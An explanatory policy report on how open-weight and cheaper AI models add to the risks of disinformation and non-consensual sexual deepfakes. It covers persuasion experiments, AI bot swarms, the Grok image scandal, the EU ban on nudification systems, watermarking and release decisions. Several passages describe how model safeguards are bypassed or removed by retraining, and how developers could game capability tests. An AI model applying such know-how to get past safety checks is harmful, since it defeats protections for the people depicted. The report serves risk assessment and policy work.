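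They put conventional video advertising at $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheap by comparison. But they assumed that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess from 12 experts, and that the chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

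In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters and paid them to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

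Four in ten users of the persuasive version never encountered the argument, although the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Although the mentions of basic income were brief, users rated the persuasive version as slightly more biased. A chatbot that pushed the argument harder might persuade more people, but users would notice it more easily. The experiment tested a chatbot that people had chosen to use, so it doesn't show what large numbers of fake accounts could do.

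### Many accounts that seem to agree

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that AI swarms are a serious danger. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to replies, and operate across platforms with little human oversight. Each message may persuade little on its own, but people take cues from what others seem to think and assume those others are independent.

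Suppose 40 residents discuss a local plan online and 30 of them support it. Thirty fake accounts opposing the plan would cut its apparent support from 75 per cent to 43 per cent without changing anyone's mind. Some residents might then follow the apparent majority. This partly answers the demand argument, because the residents were already reading the discussion and didn't have to go looking for false stories.

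Schroeder and colleagues call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims", and the parts of their argument have very different support.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Language models can change opinions | Observed in experiments |
| AI fakes appear in election campaigns | Observed in 2024 in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States |
| Propagandists fill the web with copied articles so that AI models will learn from them | Copying observed; purpose inferred from the sites' design and low human traffic |
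| Thousands of accounts coordinate and adapt with little human help | Forecast |
| Their false consensus shifts public opinion | Forecast |

In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay about the article, three of its writers likewise say that they "foresee" swarms.

The article's main historical example gives the forecast little support. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits on what human staff can do. More posts alone would not have reached the other 99 per cent of users, though better targeting might have.

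Swarms could also benefit most from cheap inference, because each account has to read a discussion before replying and nobody reviews the drafts. If 1,000 accounts each posted 50 replies a day, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 100 each time, they would cost about $1,100 a month at DeepSeek-V4-Flash's price. The five volunteers with $500 a month couldn't afford that, but they could if the price fell tenfold. A state agency could already pay for it. Both would still have to keep the accounts from being removed.

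### Doubting genuine pictures

Convincing fakes may also make people doubt real images. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which seeing one short deepfake made people rate all types of media as less credible, even after they learned it was fake. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. A lasting effect would matter because people already lean towards doubt. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news.

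Warnings can add to this scepticism without reliably protecting people from being misled. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, on a misleading article written by AI. Warning people in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, whereas correcting the article afterwards did. Both experiments used text, so they don't show whether a correction works as well against a false picture.

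Politicians can exploit the doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay find limited evidence that this can help a politician, and no systematic evidence that it has changed major political debates. The tactic is older than today's AI generators. Simon, Altay and Mercier give the example of Donald Trump questioning whether the "Access Hollywood" tape, a damaging recording of him, was authentic.

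Anyone can call a real picture fake without using a model. The audience only needs to know that convincing fakes exist, and most audiences knew that well before late 2026. One more generator therefore adds very little to the problem. All the generators released since 2022 may together have made such denials more believable, but researchers could detect that only by comparing against a fixed-date baseline.

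### What a lower price can change

A simple formula shows where production costs enter:

> people persuaded = people reached × share of them who change their minds

Suppose the volunteers using Heron have 3,000 followers, who each see 20 of the group's posts a month. That makes 60,000 views a month whether the volunteers write 8,000 captions or 10,000. The extra 2,000 captions would increase the group's influence only if the volunteers could pick better ones from the larger supply or use them to reach new people, such as residents of a town with no local newspaper.

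Cheaper inference can matter more when the content is a long conversation or a stream of replies, because the computing needed then grows with the number of people reached. Even so, a 90 per cent fall in the cost of inference is evidence only of how much more someone could publish or how many more conversations they could hold. To show that it increased their influence, researchers would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not.

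## Assessing manipulated images of real people separately

The number of people reached and persuaded is a useful measure of harm from disinformation, but not from non-consensual intimate imagery. A fake sexual image can harm the person it shows even if only a few classmates see it and all of them know it is fake. A blackmailer may never publish the image. Kapoor and colleagues mention the use of such images for extortion as well as their emotional toll on victims.

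The perpetrator can be a private individual with no followers, staff or budget. Influence operations spend much of their effort maintaining accounts, checking drafts and finding an audience, but someone who wants to humiliate one person can skip that. Making the image is most of their work, so a tool that makes it easier can lead directly to harm.

Cheaper vision-language models such as the hypothetical Heron don't make it easier to create manipulated images of real people, because they can't produce images. The assessment therefore covers image and video generators, and unified models that can edit images.

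### The same six steps, two different answers

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to manipulated intimate images and to automated searches for software flaws.

| Step | Intimate images | Searches for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals or online groups, targeting people they know and public figures | Individual hackers, small groups or states |
| Existing risk | Manual photo editing, and an older automated service that had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | Attackers already had automated tools, and need to find only one flaw |
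| Existing defences | Platforms can limit the spread, and a non-profit coordinates removal across sites | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Vast numbers of images and several incidents with real victims | No known case of successful malicious use |
| Ease of defence | Hard to stop the models spreading, but possible to act against specialised versions and the images | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
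| Main assumption | People will go on misusing models that are already public | Defenders will continue to have the best tools |

They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for intimate images and low for finding software flaws, partly because a company can use a flaw-finding model to repair its software before anyone attacks it, while an image generator gives a woman no such protection against fakes. Keeping a model on a provider's servers also does more to prevent misuse with images, because the provider has good reason to refuse any request for a sexual image of a real person. With software, it struggles to tell security staff from criminals, since both may ask for the same search for flaws.

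The low rating dates from February 2024 and depended on the lack of known cases and on defenders keeping their advantage. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an assessor should redo the analysis before relying on the rating. The finding on intimate images is stronger because that harm had already happened.

However, "considerable" describes the risk from open models as a group, compared with older tools such as photo editing. A new open generator doesn't necessarily add considerable risk beyond the ones people can already download, so the earlier advice to use two baselines applies here too. Open image generators have made this abuse much easier since 2022, but one more of the same quality may change little.

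### Which open video generators people misuse

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that video generators were repeating the history of image generators. They identified ten popular families of open-weight video generators, each downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month from a large model-sharing site. They then examined over 50 websites, apps and chat groups. Most had no usable counts, which left six Reddit forums, a community site for sharing models, and an archive of that site.

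For each family, they counted search results and divided its share of the results in sexual forums by its share in ordinary forums. A ratio above 1 means that the family is more prominent in the sexual forums. For example, one family had 40.1 per cent of the results in the sexual forums and 15.8 per cent in the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54.

Two families accounted for about 86 per cent of the results in the sexual forums, compared with 40 per cent in the ordinary ones. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use four families disproportionately for sexual content. The table gives the ratios for these four, with letters in place of names.

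| Family | Reddit results | Models on the sharing site and archive | Videos on the sharing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| B | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| C | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| D | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only family A is above 1 on every measure, so the evidence against the other three is mixed. Popularity also explains part of the concentration, since family A accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos on the sharing site but also 91 per cent of the ordinary ones.

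Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not search for non-consensual images, so they counted all sexual content and assumed that the two are correlated. Some of that content shows invented people or consenting adults. The counts can help identify which models deserve attention, but they don't measure how many people the models have harmed.

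### The choices of developers and model-sharing sites

Kamachee and colleagues hold developers responsible for foreseeable harm if they train a realistic video generator without effectively filtering out sexual material, add too few safeguards afterwards, and publish the weights. People can switch off the filters on a downloaded model, so its training data matters more. A model that was never trained on sexual images is harder to misuse, because somebody has to train it on them first.

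The main evidence for filtering training data comes from three generations of one company's open image generator. The company removed adult content from the training data for the second generation, but apparently not for the first or third. On the sharing site, three searches for sexual images returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third.

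That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of filtering. The site also listed 37,075 sexual variants of the first generation and 186 of the second, but the ratio of sexual to ordinary variants fell only from 0.49 to 0.20. These figures imply about 76,000 ordinary variants of the first generation and fewer than 1,000 of the second, so people hardly used the second generation for anything. Some users said they had abandoned it because of the filtering, which may be why the company changed course. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or users' tastes may also have contributed.

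A developer's statement that it filtered the data isn't enough either. The developer of family A said in a single sentence that it had done so, without explaining how, and family A still dominated the sexual content. None of the ten developers' technical reports mentioned a staged release or any attempt to remove sexual abilities after training, or described testing what the model could do once somebody had altered it. Licences for five families prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery, but a developer can hardly enforce a licence on a private computer. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply.

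They also blame model-sharing sites that host specialised versions and don't look for misuse. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, the community site banned models that imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another site. That site's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but it left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

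Kamachee and colleagues argue that one company's precautions are still useful after careless companies have released their models, because small obstacles deter many people, particularly as many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined users could still find free copies.

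The comparison is reasonable for a teenager who would otherwise have to install and adapt a model, but weaker for one who can open a website where someone else has already done that. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 providers of synthetic intimate images whose websites had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. A careful new release would make little difference to those visitors unless someone also closed the websites.

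### The Grok case

Grok users were making sexualised pictures of real people on an enormous scale a few weeks after data from November 2025 had suggested that hosted products were the smaller problem. Kamachee and colleagues had checked Grok's video generator for comparison and found a ratio of 0.58 in the Reddit forums, well below those of families A and B, even though Grok's developer, xAI, deliberately allowed some sexual content.

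The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let X users edit pictures, including those posted by others. In the following days, users bypassed Grok's safeguards to make sexualised images of identifiable people, some of them children. The companies say they began investigating on 28 December.

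Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made use different definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million images Grok made, that share gives about 3 million. The centre's estimate includes more than 23,000 images of children.

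Neither figure is a count of non-consensual images. Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes that the centre didn't see the original photographs or the requests, and didn't determine whether anyone had consented. If one in a hundred of the 3 million showed a real person without their consent, that would still be 30,000 images in 11 days.

The timing of the surge also matters for the argument that the capability already exists. Grok had been able to edit images in public threads since about April 2025, and xAI improved the quality in July, but the surge came in December, when editing became more convenient. The images Grok posted in those threads were public by default, so users got an audience as well as a picture. A perpetrator who runs an open model at home doesn't get that convenience or audience.

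### Whether openness is the deciding factor

Grok shows that hosting a model does not make it safe, but a hosted model can do much better. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data, the requests and the finished pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale. An open image generator released four months later, without effective safeguards, became a common tool for making such images.

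xAI's weakness seems to have been that it made little use of the control it had. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month late that year. None of the three annual risk reports that X had published under EU law assessed Grok.

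Because xAI hosted Grok, it could still change it for everyone. X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added technical blocks days later. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites AI Forensics, a non-profit, which found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January. By mid-January, it found them in about 10 per cent. The measure is crude because it includes ordinary beach pictures, but such a large fall within two weeks suggests the restrictions worked to some extent.

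The restrictions could not undo the harm to people whose pictures had already spread. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the image was still available at its direct URL.

When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful images Grok had made, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to count them for its standalone app. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. In June the commissioner concluded that the companies had still not shown that their new safeguards worked. The companies disagreed, saying that they were taking all reasonable steps and that users are primarily responsible for what they generate.

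Monitoring protects people less against manipulated images of individuals than against a large campaign. Alder, the imaginary hosted generator from an earlier example, closes an account after an average of 500 pictures, which slows down someone who wants 10,000 pictures but not someone who wants one. Refusals therefore matter more, and they have to be very reliable. If a provider refuses 80 per cent of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it refuses 99 per cent, the chance is still about 10 per cent. Suspending users after a few refused requests would lower both figures.

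As with Alder and Birch, the risk that an open generator adds depends on how well the hosted alternative's provider polices it. In early January 2026, an open model of the same quality as Grok would have added little to what someone with an X account could already do.

### What cheaper inference adds

Price was not holding back perpetrators who wanted still images. When an image costs 1 cent, a tenfold price cut saves someone who wants a single image less than a cent. Perpetrators could also already generate images at home, since many well-known image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. A faster image generator with no new abilities therefore adds little for the individual perpetrator.

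The saving is larger for anyone who offers such images to the public. A website that makes 100,000 pictures a month would pay $1,000 at 1 cent each, and $100 if the price fell tenfold. Its owner could then more easily make the site free, which would attract people who would not have paid. Payment companies, whose pressure helped bring about the sharing site's ban in 2025, would also have less influence over a free site.

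Video differs from still images in both cost and timing. At the hypothetical price of 50 cents a clip used earlier, the same website would pay $50,000 for 100,000 videos, and a tenfold price drop would reduce that to $5,000. Cheaper inference could let websites offer free video generation that they previously couldn't afford. If a video generator were compressed to fit on an ordinary laptop, people who could previously make only still images could also make videos.

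A new video generator also has fewer earlier tools to be compared with. Kamachee and colleagues argue that video generators reached the threshold in 2025 and 2026 that image generators reached in 2022. Before that, people could animate the output of image generators, but this usually took longer and looked worse. The argument that the capability already exists is therefore weaker for video than for still images, though it gets stronger with each release of a capable open model.

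Some evidence suggests that video abuse is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that the number of realistic AI videos of such abuse it discovered rose by 26,362 per cent between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large usually means the starting number was small, and better detection can also raise the count. The figure can't show whether lower prices, better quality or open weights caused the growth.

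### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The European Union had mostly dealt with sexual deepfakes through its rules on privacy and transparency. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-led work on the ban, as saying people perceived a gap in the law. The Grok case gave the Parliament a reason to fill it. Eunews (2026) reports that the Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban, and that its committees backed one in March by 101 votes to 9.

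The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling, providing or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

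The ban covers both apps built to make such images and systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image generator can therefore break the law if its safeguards are too weak, whatever its developer intended. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

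Those examples suit a hosted product better than an open-weight one. Regulators may have to decide whether filters that users can remove are enough for an open release, or whether the developer must also keep sexual material out of the training data. The ban can still apply to a website that runs an old open model.

The wording may also leave out much of what Grok produced. Many of the reported images showed people in bikinis or other minimal clothing, and it isn't clear that these count as showing intimate parts or sexually explicit activities. The ban doesn't cover political fakes. A fake photograph of a candidate being arrested contains nothing sexual, so a developer could comply with the ban and still release a generator that easily makes such pictures.

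The EU's ban had applied for only a day when NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but enforcement of older rules has also been slow. The EU's investigation of X over Grok was still unresolved that week, and Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than enforcing the existing ones. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) opened on 12 January and had produced no finding by its October update. Canada's commissioner reached a finding, but IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the office lacks the power to enforce it effectively.

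## Choosing between release conditions, platform measures and rules

The ban on nudification systems applies to people who offer or use a tool. Other responses limit what a model learns, who can download it, or how far a fake spreads. The table shows which ones still work after a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Response | Step it acts on | After the weights are public | Cost to legitimate users |
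|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model is able to do | Still works unless someone retrains the model | Worse results on lawful tasks that need the removed material |
| Staged or gated release | Who gets the model, and when | Stops working | Delays, applications and rejections |
| Safeguards built into the model | What the model agrees to produce | Work until someone removes them | Refusals of harmless requests |
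| Hosting only | Every request | Doesn't apply, because the weights stay private | No private or offline use |
| Rules on model-sharing sites | How easily people find altered copies | Work on that site | Lawful versions may disappear too |
| Limits on social platforms | Spread | Work whichever model someone used | Mistaken limits on genuine posts |
| Watermarks and provenance labels | Recognition of AI content | Optional for whoever runs the copy | Little, apart from some loss of privacy |

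The best choice depends on which step is hardest for the person misusing the model. In intimate image abuse, most of the work is making the image, so limits on the image generator can prevent harm. Influence operations have more trouble finding an audience than producing content, so limits on spread should do more against them than limits on a model that writes captions.

### What developers can do before release

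Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, without losing performance on unrelated tasks.

Filtering does much less against false captions. A model needs the same skill to write "Flood in Győr, 2026" under the wrong photograph as under the right one, so there is no separate body of harmful text to remove from the training data. The operator also supplies the false story in the request, and a filtered model can still use it.

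In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups access to a model. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example but offer no evidence that it prevented misuse. Staging mainly gives developers time to find faults and warn defenders. Gated release, which limits downloads to approved users, can restrict access for longer, but an approved user could pass on a copy.

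Developers want safeguards that survive modification, but current ones are fragile. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of harmful retraining can undo a model's safety training, and that retraining on harmless data can weaken it by accident. "Unlearning" methods, meant to delete dangerous knowledge, have tended to hide it instead. Some tests also make safeguards look more durable than they are. A newer idea is to confine certain abilities to separate parts of the model and leave those parts out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

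Removable safeguards still have some value. For example, a developer can supply a second model that screens requests and answers. Anyone running the weights can switch it off, but it prevents accidental misuse and stops people who won't make the effort to disable it.

Hosting only is the one release option that lets a developer correct mistakes for every user, as OpenAI did when it changed how ChatGPT handled fake government memos. Grok showed that this control achieves little when a provider uses it poorly. The EU's AI Office has tried to limit when developers of the most powerful models can cite less careful rivals as a reason to relax their own precautions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the office would accept this argument only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

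### Model-sharing sites and social platforms

After a model's release, the sites that distribute it are among the few places where anyone can check who downloads it. Tse and colleagues suggest identity checks and monitoring there. Sites can also delete versions built for abuse. However, licence restrictions often get lost when someone uploads an altered model, and a determined uploader can defeat the software that traces a copy to the original. Sites also need to cooperate, since users can move banned models from one site to another, as they did in 2025.

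Such rules work better for intimate images than for political captions. A site can recognise a model trained to imitate a particular actress, but a version of Heron adapted for Hungarian captions looks the same whether a newspaper or a propagandist plans to use it.

Social platforms can remove fake accounts, stop recommending a post or attach a correction. These measures work equally well whether a picture came from an open model, a hosted model or a photo editor. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* explains that EU law requires the largest platforms to assess every year risks such as coordinated manipulation, and to give approved researchers access to data. The United States has no comprehensive equivalent. The Federal Election Commission can act against candidates and their agents but not against foreign states or private firms abroad. Constitutional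 protection for anonymous political speech also limits what Congress could require.

Limits on spread are a reasonable choice because spreading is the step where most disinformation operations fail, but there is little public evidence of how much these limits reduce the reach of AI-made disinformation. In October 2025, members of Congress were still asking platforms how common automated accounts were.

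### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a pattern in the content that software can detect but people don't notice. A provenance label is a record attached to the file that shows where it came from and how it was edited. The label can carry more detail, but a screenshot of the content won't include it.

One common method of marking text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half and nudges the model towards words from one half. Ordinary writing takes about half its words from each. If marked writing takes 70 per cent from the favoured half, a 200-word article will contain 140 favoured words, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. A 20-word caption will contain 14, which happens by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Captions this short therefore can't be marked reliably, even when the model runs on a provider's own servers.

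Nobody can enforce either kind of mark on a model that someone runs privately. The marking step is usually separate from the model, so the user can leave it out. Developers can try to build a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove it by retraining or editing the model or changing how it runs. A mark can therefore show that a picture came from a particular generator, but an unmarked picture may still be AI-generated.

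### What the EU's labelling rules require now

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who supply generative systems, to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers, who use those systems, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market by that date, the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until 2 December to mark the output. That deadline has passed, so the marking duty now covers older systems too. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

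The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Commission has since judged the code adequate, but signing it does not legally guarantee compliance. According to Faegre Drinker, the code generally expects providers to use several layers of marking, which makes sense because each layer can fail in a different way.

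Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, reports that the Commission's guidelines exempt some output from marking, including translations, standard editing that leaves the meaning unchanged, and short texts such as captions. Much of the text a cheap vision-language model writes may therefore be unmarked even when its provider follows the law. The rules should help most with pictures and video from hosted generators. They will do little against a propagandist outside the EU who runs an open model and does not intend to label its output.

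### Whether to lower computing thresholds

The AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this brings extra duties. Small and sparse models fall well below that threshold. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 3 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10²³ operations, about 5% of the threshold.

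Puri argues that lowering limits on computing would restrict ordinary users first. He estimated the computing that five legitimate jobs need and concluded that each takes more than any of the harmful campaigns he simulated. The figures below are his, converted to single operations.

| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| A day of transcription for a 20-person call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening email for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
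| Object recognition during four hours of driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

The word "each" is too broad. Puri's simulated Twitter campaign takes more operations than the first two jobs, between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ by the rule of thumb for running a model. The email figure is also too low because of an arithmetic error. A thousand employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, makes 10 million tokens, not 800,000, which raises the estimate to about 10¹⁶ operations.

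Puri's conclusion still holds after the correction. Any computing limit low enough to cover the Twitter campaign would also cover protein research and the training of recommendation systems. He accepts, however, that controls on computing can restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

He suggests instead testing what models can do, though such tests go out of date and a dishonest developer could train a model to score badly on them. A test of caption writing would also be too broad, because it would flag every model that writes well.

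### Whether detection keeps pace

Detection can mean checking whether AI made something or checking whether it deceives people. Only the second check should flag a real flood photograph with a false caption.

*VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) tested the second kind of detection on 31,339 news articles, each with its main picture. The articles came from 58 sources between May 2023 and September 2024. GPT-4o labelled each one as likely or unlikely disinformation, and 22 experts checked the labels. Nineteen open models then classified the articles, nine using text alone and ten using text and pictures.

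The best vision-language model in this main test, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, was right 74.8 per cent of the time, and the best text-only model was right 70.3 per cent of the time. Answering "likely" every time would have scored 57 per cent. A version of the Llama model about eight times as large reached only 76.8 per cent. Pictures usually helped, but one Qwen vision-language model did slightly worse than its text-only counterpart.

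Detection became harder when Raza and colleagues altered the articles. The vision-language models lost roughly 10 to 13 points on F1 when both text and picture were distorted. A Llama model with extra training for the task fell from 75.9 to 53.5 per cent accuracy. Some of the alterations inserted words such as "not", which can turn a false statement into a true one, so part of the drop may reflect labels that were no longer correct.

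The "likely disinformation" label needs caution because it may partly measure slanted writing instead of falsehood. Under the project's definition, an item counts as likely disinformation only if it uses a verifiably false or manipulated element to persuade. Yet 57 per cent of the articles got that label, and the sources included Reuters, the Associated Press and other mainstream outlets. The experts spent a little over 500 hours on 62,678 items, or about half a minute each, while the average article ran to 1,169 words. People do seem to have applied the guidelines consistently, since two experts who labelled 200 items without AI help in a separate audit matched the main labels 92 per cent of the time.

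The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Newer results on detecting AI-made content are less encouraging. The Regulatory Review cites a study that found AI-written election disinformation indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases examined. Chatbots also did badly at identifying AI-generated pictures in the Brennan Center's tests. Checking for a hidden watermark works much better, but only when the generator added one.

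Better models should help more with checking claims than with recognizing AI content. Generators leave fewer visible mistakes each year, whereas a contradiction between a caption and a picture remains however good the picture is. But one common mistake in *VLDBench* was to accept an old photograph presented as new. A model can't detect this from the picture alone and needs an archive or a search engine to find where the picture first appeared.

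Defenders also gain from cheap models. A fact-checker could use the same sparse model to caption 100,000 photographs in a few hours, and can run it on their own machines to keep a source's photographs private. Training also helps small models catch up. In *VLDBench*, it raised the F1 score of Phi-3-Vision, one of the smaller models, from 63.0 to 70.9 per cent, close to the 72.5 per cent that the Llama model scored without training.

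Defenders need much higher accuracy than propagandists, who lose almost nothing by discarding a bad draft. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are deceptive. A detector that is right 75 per cent of the time would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 2,475 genuine posts. At 99 per cent, it would catch 99 and wrongly flag 99 genuine ones. Platforms can therefore use cheap models to choose posts for people to review, but automatic removal would silence many honest users.

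### What restrictions would forgo

Restricting open models would also limit legitimate uses. A hospital or newspaper can run an open model without sending confidential pictures to another company, and a clinic with no reliable internet connection can use one offline. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally and to check a developer's claims. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt an open model themselves. Small firms can build products without paying to train a model, which reduces dependence on a few providers.

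Tse and colleagues list these benefits but don't measure them for a particular release. An assessor should measure benefits and risks against the same baseline. If another open model already writes good Hungarian, a new one adds little for Hungarian newspapers or propagandists. Counting all the benefits of openness but only the added risk would bias the assessment towards release, and the reverse would bias it towards restriction.

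### A release decision, step by step

Suppose the team behind Heron, the imaginary vision-language model, has not yet released it. Heron is a sparse model with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights need 10 GB of memory, so it fits on many gaming laptops.

The team first tests whether Heron gives anyone a new ability. Hungarian readers rate harmless captions from Heron, the best older open model that fits on the same laptop, a cheap hosted product and the best tools of 2023. The same volunteers review 20,000 drafts from each source, which takes 83 hours per source at 15 seconds a draft. They find 10,000 of Heron's captions usable (50 per cent), compared with 8,000 (40 per cent) each for the older open model and the hosted product, and 500 (2.5 per cent) for the 2023 tools. In English, Heron and the older open model do equally well.

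Specialists then privately test how Heron behaves after someone modifies it. The team also tests the compressed version that most people will use, and measures how often Heron detects that a caption contradicts its photograph.

Heron adds moderate risk in one language, and the older open model would remain available even if the team withheld Heron. The team therefore decides to give Hungarian fact-checkers access to a hosted version for a month, then publish the weights. It will also publish the test results for each language, a screening model and a tool for checking captions. It withholds an experimental version trained to write persuasive social media posts and the details of how the specialists defeated Heron's safeguards, since neither would help ordinary users much. Because Heron reaches the EU market after 2 August 2026, the team doesn't get the extra four months to comply with the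 marking rules and must mark any output they cover from the first day.

A one-sentence warning would satisfy the NeurIPS checklist, but the team writes a statement that others can test:

> Heron reads photographs and writes text, but cannot create or edit pictures. Someone could use it to write false captions for real photographs. In 83 hours of review, Hungarian-speaking volunteers obtained 10,000 usable captions with Heron, 8,000 with the best earlier model that runs on the same laptop, and 500 with 2023 tools. We found no gain in English. We did not test other languages or whether false captions would reach or persuade anyone. Users can remove Heron's safeguards, and we cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies. We will repeat these tests before releasing a version with new training data, new tools or the ability to make pictures.

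The decision would be different if the best existing model or product had produced only 500 usable Hungarian captions, because Heron would then have increased the group's output twentyfold. The team would have good reason to keep the Hungarian version on its own servers, at least through the next election, and to publish weights trained on less Hungarian text instead. Hungarian newspapers would be unable to run the better version privately, and the team should state that drawback alongside the risk.
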